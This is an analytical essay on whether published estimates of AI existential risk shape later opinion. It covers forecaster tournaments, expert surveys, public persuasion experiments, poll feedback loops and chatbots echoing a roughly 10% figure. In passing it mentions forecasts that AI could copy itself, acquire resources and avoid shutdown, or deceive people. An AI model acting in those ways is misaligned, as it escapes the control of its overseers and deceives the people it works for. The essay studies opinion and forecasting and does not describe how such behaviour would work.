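In two projects, AI experts and skilled forecasters spent weeks or months exchanging estimates of AI risk and arguing about them, and neither group moved far towards the other. A third, much larger study showed AI experts one another's answers, but the paper does not report how much they then changed their own. All three studies concern AI risk itself, unlike most of the evidence so far. Yet people who follow the subject closely say they take many of their views from others. This could be consistent with the small changes in the first two projects if people defer mainly to those they already trust, and do so before anyone surveys them.

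### Do most AI forecasts come from the same few people?

People interested in AI often ask each other for their timelines, meaning their forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone such as human-level ability. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that only a small fraction of those who answer have worked out their own forecast. The rest may treat each other's views as independent when they all come from the same few people (Clarke's example was ten). Clarke thought discussions of p(doom) might have the same problem.

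If Clarke is right, someone who hears "2040" from a dozen acquaintances will be much too confident in it. A commenter on the post recalled that in 2018 over a dozen people said AI would soon pass a certain threshold, citing smart people they trusted. The commenter spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. About a year later, Hassabis turned out to be right. Deferring led these people to a correct forecast, but their dozen or so forecasts may have provided little more evidence than a single one.

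People can also find it hard to notice when they are deferring. Suppose a respected researcher says that human-level AI is ten years away because chips are improving quickly. A listener who adopts the forecast may think the argument persuaded them, although they would have dismissed the same argument from a stranger. Another commenter believed this happens often. Clarke replied that accepting an argument because it is convincing doesn't count as deference. That seems right as a definition, but the listener still has to work out whether they were convinced by the argument or deferred to the researcher.

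In October 2022, Clarke also surveyed 91 users of LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites where people discuss AI risk at length, asking which sources they deferred to most, second most and third most on timelines. Respondents named their own view and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who had written a long report on timelines, at least twice as often as any other source. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, also well-known writers on AI, came next. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third hardly changed the results.

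There are fewer independent sources than even these few names suggest. Clarke put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in a single cluster because their views seemed to rest on similar assumptions or arguments. The survey also did not capture longer chains, in which a respondent names one person who relies on another.

Metaculus and the early rounds of ESPAI both ranked below all six of these answers. So published aggregates mattered less to these respondents than a few individuals did, and the influence of those individuals isn't feedback in the strict sense. But the aggregates could still have influenced the respondents indirectly, if Cotra or the others had taken them into account.

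The sample was small and self-selected, since anyone who saw the invitation could respond, and forum users are not necessarily AI experts. Respondents listed names but were not asked how much weight they gave each one. The results probably also overstate how independent respondents' views were, because having one's own view is a mark of status on these forums. One respondent later suspected that what had felt like an independent opinion had come largely from the people around them.

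### Four months of argument in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether people would change their minds when they discussed their forecasts with people who disagreed. It ran from June to October 2022, and its 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war and biological threats. They forecast the main dangers to humanity, explained their forecasts to each other and could revise them. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as good forecasts.

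| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The experts in the first two rows specialise in AI, and those in the last two come from all the fields. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. According to the organisers' summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the gap between the two sides in percentage points was larger for AI than for any other danger.

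The participants must have started about as far apart as they finished. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reported "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

Critics suggested that the two sides still disagreed because they had engaged too little or because the arguments were poorly presented. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about human extinction from AI before, and had to absorb them while answering a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a participant, said that after so much time on LessWrong he had been unprepared for intelligent people who thought recent AI advances were mostly hype. If these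 critics are right, a longer and better-organised exchange should bring the two sides closer.

### Two months with the other side

The same research group, the Forecasting Research Institute, tried this in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described the results in a report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which later became an article in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament.

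The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population under a million, or the world economy under $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics first read a set of essays on why AI might be dangerous. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's views. Participants also debated on an online forum, and most of the sceptics questioned outside experts in three further sessions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on these activities, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

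| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

How much the two groups converged depends on the measure. The gap between their medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. That median went from 250 times the sceptics' to 167 times, so the groups remained far apart. The sceptics' mean also fell, so by that measure they moved slightly away from the concerned group. Each group had only eleven people, so its median is the sixth-highest answer, and one or two people can shift it.

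In Becker and colleagues' trivia experiments, participants who moved towards other people's average initially went about 37% of the way. Here, the concerned group's median moved 20% of the way to the sceptics' starting median, while the sceptics' median moved less than 0.1% of the way to the concerned group's.

Some participants gave reasons for changing their forecasts that were unrelated to the other side's arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited how policymakers and the public had responded to AI since the release of GPT-4, which OpenAI launched just before the project began. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell short of one, and the sixth gave no reason. So at most three of the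 six would have said that the sceptics persuaded them. But people don't always know what has influenced them, and Rosenberg and colleagues had no comparison group that followed the same news without taking part in the discussions.

One of these explanations is a reason not to assume that published concern always increases concern. A participant who halved their forecast, from 60% to 30%, did so partly because a shift in public attitudes had led to "a public statement by most of the leading figures", very probably the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from May 2023. The participant took this to mean that governments and companies were now more likely to act on the danger, not that the danger was greater than they had thought. If many people reason like this, widely reported alarm could lower later estimates, whereas anchoring or a bandwagon effect would raise them.

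Rosenberg and colleagues think the project counts against the critics' explanation, because participants spent a great deal of time on it and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. That seems fair, but the choice of participants made large changes unlikely. The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly. They chose the sceptics from people who had taken part in a 2022 tournament with many worried experts and kept their forecasts below 1%, which excluded anyone those experts had persuaded.

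### Showing 272 experts each other's answers

Participants in both projects met and argued with their opponents, which involves much more than reading a headline or a published median. The Delphi study of 272 AI experts, which ran in three rounds in September, October and November 2025, is a closer test of feedback.

For each risk they knew about, the experts estimated severity by dividing 100 probability points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. They also rated on five-point scales how vulnerable various groups and industries were to the risk, and who was responsible for dealing with it. Between rounds, the organisers sent out histograms of the answers and a language model's summaries of the experts' anonymous comments. According to one summary,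 some experts expected substantial to severe harm from AI pursuing its own goals, while others found the danger implausible with current systems.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* does not report how the averages or the spread of answers changed from round to round, so its headline results can't show whether experts moved towards each other. For example, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%, but readers can't tell whether it was higher or lower before anyone saw a histogram.

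The written comments show that at least some experts paid attention to the group's answers and reacted to them in different ways. One had learned from other people's comments that the pollution of public information happens when companies deploy AI systems, and so held those companies primarily responsible. Another, who rated every group as highly vulnerable to false information, wrote "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". A third thought the consensus rested on a misunderstanding of what AI developers can technically do. A fourth raised some ratings but stayed sceptical about others. The organisers chose these excerpts partly for their variety, so we can't tell from them how common each reaction was. Nearly all of the clear reactions to the group concern vulnerability or responsibility rather than the probability of catastrophe.

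Even if the averages had barely moved, that would be hard to interpret, because the questionnaire in later rounds already contained each expert's previous answers. Experts could keep an answer by leaving it alone, but changing one took thought and effort. The average expert claimed knowledge of about eight of the 24 risks, and rating eight risks in full meant making 224 separate judgements of vulnerability and responsibility, as well as answering the severity questions. An unchanged answer might mean that the expert had looked at the histogram and still held the same view, or that the expert was too tired to reconsider.

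A hypothetical example shows how much movement pre-filling old answers could hide. Suppose every expert, if asked afresh, would move a quarter of the way to the group's average. The standard deviation of their answers would then fall by 25%. If only three in ten reopened their old answers, and those experts were otherwise typical, it would fall by only about 7%.

One advantage of pre-filling is that it reduces the random error that can look like movement towards the group, as in the revision tests of economic forecasters. An expert who overwrites an old answer presumably meant to change it. In a study like this one, changed answers would therefore be more trustworthy than unchanged ones.

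Only 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. If those who felt they disagreed with the group were more likely to drop out, the answers would have converged even if nobody changed their mind. Any comparison between rounds should therefore include only the experts who completed all three. It would also need a group that answered again without seeing the histograms, because some people revise an estimate after thinking about it for longer.

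The final level of agreement doesn't show whether the experts changed their ratings after seeing those of others. They reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of risk and group where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". The extreme cases may have been more obvious, or the experts may have been swayed more by a histogram piled up at one end of the scale than by one with a low hump in the middle. Only the ratings from earlier rounds could help to distinguish these explanations.

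A panel that surveys the same experts over a long period, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's new Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, could provide better evidence. Readers who commented on *Introducing LEAP* were already discussing how the panel's website presented results and looking forward to its later surveys on risk. Panellists can also look up published results, even if the questionnaire doesn't include them. Unless the organisers record what each panellist has seen, it will be hard to tell whether a rise in risk estimates between surveys was caused by a new AI system or by the panel's own earlier findings.

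### Why did people move so little?

One explanation is that people in the tournament and the collaboration had firm views, based on assumptions that seeing another person's estimate wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. Someone who starts from either position can learn that others estimate 0.1% or 25%, understand why, and see no reason to change their own estimate.

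The pattern of agreement fits this explanation. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100, with medians of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. They also gave similar chances (40% and 30%) of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. They disagreed mainly about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

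New facts might not change their estimates much either, at least before 2030. The participants looked for questions whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated from the participants' own forecasts that the answer should close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. If participants expect so little change from a direct test of dangerous abilities, it's not surprising that seeing each other's estimates didn't change their own much.

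People who hold firm views may still have got them from others. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people in the tournament who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological threats and nuclear weapons. This looks more like a general outlook than a separate assessment of each danger, and people can pick up an outlook from friends and colleagues as easily as an estimate.

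Another possible explanation is that the participants had already adjusted fully for other people's opinions before the organisers asked them anything. Someone who knows that many AI safety researchers put the risk above 10%, and has allowed for it, learns nothing from hearing it again. Their answer would not change, even though other people's opinions had shaped it. This is quite possible for the concerned group, where someone whose own reasoning led to 33% might have given the sceptics a weight of a quarter and arrived at 25%.

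It works much less well for the sceptics. A person who averages their own estimate with someone else's 25% and ends up at 0.1% can't have given the 25% a weight of more than 0.4%, even if their own estimate was zero. They could have given it more weight if they averaged the logarithms of the odds instead of the percentages. A sceptic whose own estimate was about 1 in 7,000 could then give the 25% a weight of a quarter and still end up at only 0.1%. But even then, they can't have treated the concerned group as equals, because two people who gave each other's independent impressions the same weight as their own would reach the same answer on either scale.

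So if the sceptics had deferred to anyone, it was mostly to people who agreed with them. This suggests that group identity played a part, and there is some direct evidence for that. When participants considered what might change their minds by 2030, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether their own peers would have changed theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is mainly social pressure. They argue that if people whose reasoning you trust have all become more worried, something surprising has probably happened, and it makes sense to take notice. They accept that their data can't distinguish this from a wish to agree with friends.

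Group identity might also move people's opinions further apart. A commenter on Clarke's post described "anti-deference", in which members of the AI safety community become more convinced that human-level AI is near after hearing a well-known critic say it is far off. Neither project shows this clearly. Four sceptics lowered their forecasts during the collaboration, but five raised theirs, not counting one who was correcting a typing error. Group identity also can't easily explain why the two groups agreed so closely about the next thousand years.

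I think trust within groups is the best way to reconcile Clarke's survey with the two projects.

One possible explanation is that people follow those whose judgement they already respect, and an organiser who introduces them to the opposing side is showing them people they have already decided not to follow. This is an inference, because neither project varied whose estimates the participants saw.

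The small movements are limited evidence about the effect of ordinary surveys, because the two projects recruited people with strong opinions or long forecasting records, whereas some ESPAI respondents had hardly thought about the subject. People without a settled view are probably easier to sway. And an AI researcher who reads that half of their colleagues put the risk at 5% or more is learning what people in their own profession think, rather than people in an opposing camp.

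## Does telling the public what experts or other people think change its beliefs?

Telling people what experts think usually changes their idea of expert opinion a lot but their own worries and policy views only slightly. Most of the evidence is about climate change. The most direct test on AI risk is a small, informal poll. Seeing an expert estimate seems, if anything, to have made people in the poll less worried, perhaps because it was lower than their own initial estimates.

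### Why a 5% estimate might reassure people

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of polling with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated it and gave a second estimate. Ten were about the dangers of AI. The eleventh, included for comparison, was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

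Participants' first estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. In the main round, 65% of participants kept the same estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The arguments about danger raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average. The argument from expert opinion ranked last of the eleven, below the one about music.

A commenter on the post noticed that this argument used 5% as an example of the probability experts give to human extinction, and most participants had started above that. The commenter suspected that people first gave a higher number than they really believed, then moved it towards the experts' figure. The second step would be anchoring. Even if people with a mean estimate of 24% gave the 5% a weight of only 0.07, their mean would fall by 1.3 points, enough to cancel the gain from a typical argument.

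Learning would have the same effect, since someone who says 24% and then finds out that experts say 5% has a sensible reason to lower their estimate. The poll can't separate the two explanations because everyone who read the argument saw the same figure from the same kind of source. Under both explanations, people who started below 5% would raise their estimates. AI Impacts has published the answers, which could be used to check whether they did, but too few people read this argument for the result to be convincing.

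The argument that came last could also have done so by chance. If AI Impacts divided the participants in the main round equally among the eleven arguments, about 45 people read each one and about 16 of them changed their estimate. Even if all the arguments were equally persuasive, the least successful would typically have had about six people raise their estimate and ten lower it.

The way people entered their answers also affected the results. Some typed a number, some used a slider and some chose from buttons showing ranges. People with buttons gave much lower first estimates. Nathan Young, who helped to run the poll, thinks that buttons for "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. If so, a list of options can influence people much as a published figure does. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same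 spot twice, so some of the recorded changes were due to imprecision rather than a change of mind.

In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. Estimates rose overall in the rounds without counterarguments. What people read alongside an argument may matter as much as the argument itself, although AI Impacts compared separate rounds and did not assign the counterarguments at random.

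### Headlines and expert forecasts about AI

Larger experiments have tested how news about AI affects people's views. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

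Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rate how capable AI is of causing existential harm, from 1 to 5. Headlines about extinction raised the average rating by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one person in four moving up a point. On a scale from 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31, which was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The study's main question was whether the headlines reduced concern about immediate harms, and they did not do so consistently.

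This is good evidence that alarming coverage can raise concern in the short term. It is weaker evidence about the effect of published estimates, because the comparison group read no headlines, and any expert figure would have been only part of what the others read. For the capability question, participants also rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so they could have become more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe without thinking that it probably will.

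Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested expert forecasts more directly in March 2024, in an experiment summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025). They divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. They told three groups that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, and gave each a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth, a control group, saw no date. Taken together, the forecasts increased concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income. Earlier dates generally caused no more concern than later ones.

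The dates also made little difference to when people expected job losses, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). If the dates had anchored people as strongly as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, with a pull of 0.36, people who read 2060 would have given dates about 12 years later than people who read 2026. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing a job, and Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible. If so, a forecast that people don't believe may have little influence on them, even if it is alarming.

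Messages about what scientists agree on may also affect opinions about AI's benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI*, which reports two experiments, found that such messages increased support for AI research indirectly, by making people think that more scientists agreed. An indirect effect is weaker evidence than a difference in support between people who saw a message and people who didn't, as a long dispute over climate messages shows.

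### An evening of argument at Harvard

Unlike an estimate alone, an argument gives people the reasons for a conclusion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes what happened when an audience at Harvard heard the reasons at length in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

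Of roughly 180 people there, 89 answered a survey both before and after. Their mean estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because people chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range the second time, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

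The least informed people changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had previously heard "a little" about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

These people had chosen to attend a talk based on a book with an alarming title. Before it began, their median was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a very similar question in the 2023 ESPAI, although the Harvard version also included the assumption that AI companies would face little outside interference. There was no control group, so social pressure may explain part of the rise, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge in their write-up. People who disliked the talk may also have left without answering the second survey.

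Comparing the Harvard result with the AI Impacts poll doesn't show that arguments persuade people but expert opinion doesn't. The Harvard audience had come to hear about the subject and spent an hour on it, while the poll's respondents read a few lines online. The Harvard audience also learned how worried Soares was, so it heard an argument and an expert's opinion at the same time.

### What changes when people hear about a scientific consensus?

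Climate researchers have used much larger samples to test the effect of telling people what experts think. Their usual message is that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, proposed the gateway belief model of how this message works. In the model, the message first raises people's estimate of how many scientists agree. The higher estimate makes them surer that climate change is happening, that humans cause it and that it is worrying, and these beliefs increase their support for action.

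In an experiment with 1,104 Americans, people who saw a message about scientific agreement on climate change raised their estimate of that agreement by 12.8 percentage points more than the control group did. Kahan (2017), in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, reanalysed the data and found no statistically significant effect on belief in climate change or support for action. On scales from 0 to 100, people who had seen the message scored 1.3 points higher than the control group on belief and 2.5 points higher on support. The original analysis had relied on a correlation between increases in people's estimates of scientific agreement and increases in their belief in climate change. That correlation could arise for other reasons, for instance if some people give higher answers the second time they take a survey.

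Kahan's result leaves open whether the message changed beliefs. Only one of the experiment's eleven groups was a control, so the control group probably had about 100 people. In such a small comparison, a difference of 2.5 points is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a fall of two points to a rise of seven.

Two larger experiments have estimated this effect more precisely. *The Gateway Belief Model* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019) divided 6,301 Americans almost equally between the message and a control task. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) recruited 10,527 people and showed about a third of them the standard message and another third a control message. The table gives the difference between the message and control groups in standard deviations.

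| Outcome | United States, 2019 | 27 countries, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The American effects look about twice as large, in large part because van der Linden and colleagues divided them by the standard deviation of the *changes* in people's answers, which is smaller than the standard deviation of the answers themselves. Dividing by the standard deviation of the answers gives American effects of about 0.05 on both worry and support for action.

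An effect of 0.05 is tiny. It means about 52% of people who saw the message would be more worried than the average person who didn't, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group. Većkalov and colleagues had about 3,500, and their results leave some doubt about whether worry rose at all. They found weak evidence that the message had no effect on support for action. Landrum and Slater note that some researchers have failed to replicate the model's findings, which isn't surprising with effects this small.

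Memory might account for part of the large effect on estimates of scientific agreement. In the 2015 experiment, almost a third of the people who had read "97%" answered exactly 97 when asked how many scientists agreed. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reports that the effect remains even if one assumes that every answer at or near 97% came from memory or a wish to please the researchers. The people who answered 97% also changed their own beliefs slightly more than others did, which is hard to explain if they were only repeating a number.

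The effects may also fade. Kahan describes a 2016 experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov in which a consensus message made people think it more likely that humans were causing climate change. Six months later, their estimates no longer differed significantly from those they gave before the message.

People also differ in how they respond. Kahan cites two studies in which consensus messages seemed to backfire among some Americans, supporters of free markets in one and politically sophisticated Republicans in the other. In the larger experiments, conservatives raised their estimates of scientific agreement at least as much as liberals, probably because they had started lower. Većkalov and colleagues also found that the message changed estimates more among people who hadn't heard it before, which resembles the Harvard result, where newcomers' answers changed most.

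These findings may not apply to AI risk, because the published figures measure different things. The climate message gives the share of experts who accept a fact, and people underestimated that share by 12 points on average, so the message could only raise most people's estimates. The ESPAI median is a probability, and most of the Americans in the AI Impacts poll started with a higher estimate. Telling people that "97% of scientists agree" might therefore increase concern, while telling them that "the median expert says 5%" might reduce it, even if they trust both groups of experts equally.

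The public may not trust all experts equally. *Learning from and about scientists*, an experiment with 2,545 people, found that hearing about the scientific consensus on climate change also made climate scientists seem more credible, which could account for up to 40% of the message's effect on belief. AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk range from near zero to very high. A median doesn't show that disagreement, but a news story that reports the disagreement may reduce readers' confidence in all the experts.

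### Do people join the majority?

Polls of the public can also influence people by telling them what others think. Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies: withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, signing more free trade agreements and publicly funding elections. Later in the survey, participants saw a figure for each policy's public support and answered again. The figure was presented as an average of the best polls but was actually a random number between 20% and 80%.

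People who saw 80% gave answers about 8 points higher than people who saw 20%, after adjusting for their first answers. The effect was 13.5 points for free trade, 6.3 for Afghanistan and 3.5 for election finance, and only the free trade effect was statistically significant. Rothschild and Malhotra suggest that the effect was largest for free trade because people had weaker opinions about it and were less sure what others thought. People with strong initial opinions on any issue moved less, which supports the first of these reasons. But the three estimates are so imprecise that the differences between them could be due to chance.

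If weak opinions make people easier to sway, opinions on extinction from AI may be more like those on free trade than those on issues where voters have long taken sides. Rothschild and Malhotra measured the effect immediately but did not test whether it lasted. *Exploring the effects of polls on public opinion* (Toff, 2018) presents further evidence that reports of the public's policy views can reinforce those views, but only under some conditions.

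A feedback loop requires each poll's results to influence answers to the next, so a single shift after one poll isn't enough to show one. *Do Polls Influence Opinions?* (Arnesen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2017) tested for a loop by showing real answers from a Norwegian survey to later respondents. In each batch of 425 people, a randomly chosen group saw a pie chart of earlier answers before giving their own. That group's answers then made up the chart for the next batch. The first chart used answers from only 10 to 15 people so that it would often be misleading. If polls feed on themselves, an error in that chart should have grown from batch to batch.

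The first chart on refugees showed 40% in favour of Norway accepting more Syrian refugees. Among the people who saw it, 52% were in favour, and among the next group to see a chart, 61% were. The people who saw charts never differed significantly from those who didn't. The first chart on compulsory measles vaccination showed 93% in favour. People who saw charts were slightly more supportive throughout, but again not significantly, and support was already so high that it had little room to rise. The vaccination charts did change what people thought *others* believed, as the climate messages did.

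The Norwegian and American results are compatible. In the American experiment, each extra point of published support raised people's own support by about 0.135 points (8.1 divided by 60). Suppose Norwegians who saw no chart assumed that 55% of people favoured accepting more refugees. At the American rate, a chart showing 40% would lower support by about 2 points. If half of each batch saw the chart, chance would often produce a 5-point difference between those who saw it and those who didn't, so Arnesen and colleagues could easily have missed the effect.

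An effect of that size would also fade quickly from one poll to the next. If the first poll is 15 points too low, it lowers the second by 2 points, and the second lowers the third by only 0.3. An error can grow from poll to poll only if each extra point of published support raises actual support by more than a point, and the effects in both experiments were far smaller.

### Can a poll that changes opinion still be accurate?

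In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon proved that even if publishing a poll changes opinion, there is at least one figure a pollster could publish that would still be accurate afterward. His proof assumes that opinion responds smoothly to the published figure.

Let *f*(*p*) be the percentage of people who support a candidate after a pollster publishes the figure *p*. The poll is accurate if *f*(*p*) = *p*. Support can't be below 0% or above 100%, so *f*(*p*) − *p* is at least zero when *p* is 0% and at most zero when *p* is 100%. If *f* is continuous, meaning that support never jumps in response to a tiny change in the published figure, the difference must equal zero at some value of *p* as *p* rises from 0% to 100%. A figure at which this happens is called a fixed point.

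For example, suppose 60% of people would support a policy if they thought the country was evenly split, and each extra point of published support adds 0.135 points, as in the American experiment. Then

*f*(*p*) = 60 + 0.135(*p* − 50)

If the pollster publishes 60%, support rises to 61.4% and the poll is slightly wrong. Setting *f*(*p*) equal to *p* gives 0.865*p* = 53.25, so the fixed point is about 61.6%. If the pollster publishes that figure, actual support will match it. The same method works if people prefer the underdog and a higher published figure lowers support.

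If people's response to a published forecast isn't continuous, there may be no figure that stays accurate once published. Suppose some of a party's voters stay at home whenever a poll puts it at 50% or more, because they think it will win without them. The party gets 45% of the vote if they stay at home and 55% if they don't. Any published figure of 50% or more is therefore too high, and any lower figure is too low. Real voters probably won't all change their behaviour at the same figure, so continuity is usually a reasonable approximation in a large population.

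Simon proved that there is a figure that stays accurate after people react to it, but a pollster can only find it by knowing how people will respond. If people follow the majority strongly enough over part of the range, there can be several such figures, and the figure the pollster publishes may then help determine where opinion settles.

A published figure can therefore match later opinion and still have changed it. In the example, a second poll would show 61.6% and seem to confirm the first, although 1.6 points of that support would exist only because people believed the country was not evenly split. Simon was writing about elections, where a forecast is right if it matches the vote, but a published probability of extinction could match the median answer in every later survey and still be wrong about the risk.

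## Do chatbots repeat published estimates of AI risk?

Chatbots give very similar estimates of the risk from AI, usually close to 10%, and they sometimes cite published surveys when explaining them. They may therefore pass old survey results on to people who later answer new surveys. Nobody seems to have tested whether a chatbot's answer about extinction changes what its user later tells a pollster. The nearest evidence comes from conversations about other subjects.

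A survey could influence later opinion through chatbots. Journalists and bloggers repeat its results, and AI companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on text that includes those articles. Someone might then ask a chatbot how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, get an answer that reflects the articles, and months later answer a similar question in a poll. This person may never have heard of the original survey, so asking respondents which surveys they have seen would not reveal the connection.

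Chatbots that search the web can pick up a published estimate without retraining. *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, a 2025 study of forecasting by language models, found that models shown prediction-market prices mostly gave forecasts close to those prices, though they avoided the most extreme ones.

### One question for 241 models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers ESPAI's general extinction question verbatim. The models had no web access. Each had to return a probability, a range, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk repeated every query five times and averaged the answers.

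| | Language models | AI researchers (2023 ESPAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models agree slightly less closely than the table suggests, because averaging five answers removes some of the variation. Based on the study's reliability figures, single answers, which are what a user sees, would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, still only a quarter of the researchers' figure.

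Estimates from newer models are even closer together. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points for later ones. The newer models' estimates were no higher. Kauk suggests that newer models may share more training text, including published estimates, or their developers may use similar methods to shape the models' behaviour.

Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and more plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. Users who get an answer of roughly 10% from several chatbots could easily count each one as a separate opinion, and may also wrongly conclude that human experts agree.

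About 18% of the explanations contained a word such as "survey", "poll", "expert", "researcher" or "forecaster". This is only a rough measure of how often the models relied on published opinion. A statement that researchers had not yet solved a problem would count, even if the explanation cited no estimate. The measure would also miss a survey that influenced an answer but was not mentioned in the explanation.

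In *Chance AI ends humanity*, a public log from the AI company Opper, six models chose between eight probabilities and saw each other's arguments. The explanations from Grok, Claude and Gemini all cited AI Impacts' surveys in support of 10%, and two of them gave the experts' median as 5–10%. The options didn't include 5%. Kimi's answer changed from 25% to 10%, and its explanation mentioned the surveys among other reasons. GLM 5's answer stayed at 25%, with the comment that a median hides disagreement, but the site's summary reported that all the models had agreed on 10%.

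This is a single exchange, and a model's explanation may not show what produced its answer. Still, *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), a controlled study, found that models gave more weight to answers labelled as coming from human experts than to those labelled as coming from other models.

### Why 10% and not 5%?

A model that repeated ESPAI's median answer to this question would give 5%. The survey's median for extinction caused by losing control of AI was higher, at 10%, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports figures of 10% to 25% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. A mixture of these estimates could easily come to about 10%, which is also a convenient round number.

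Kauk's prompt may also have raised the models' estimates. After the survey question, it described four possible causes of catastrophe, including AI systems that deceive people and terrorists who use AI to make pathogens. The researchers who answered ESPAI's general question saw no such list. Naming a cause seems to have raised researchers' estimates in ESPAI, but Kauk used only one prompt, so the study can't show whether the list had the same effect on the models.

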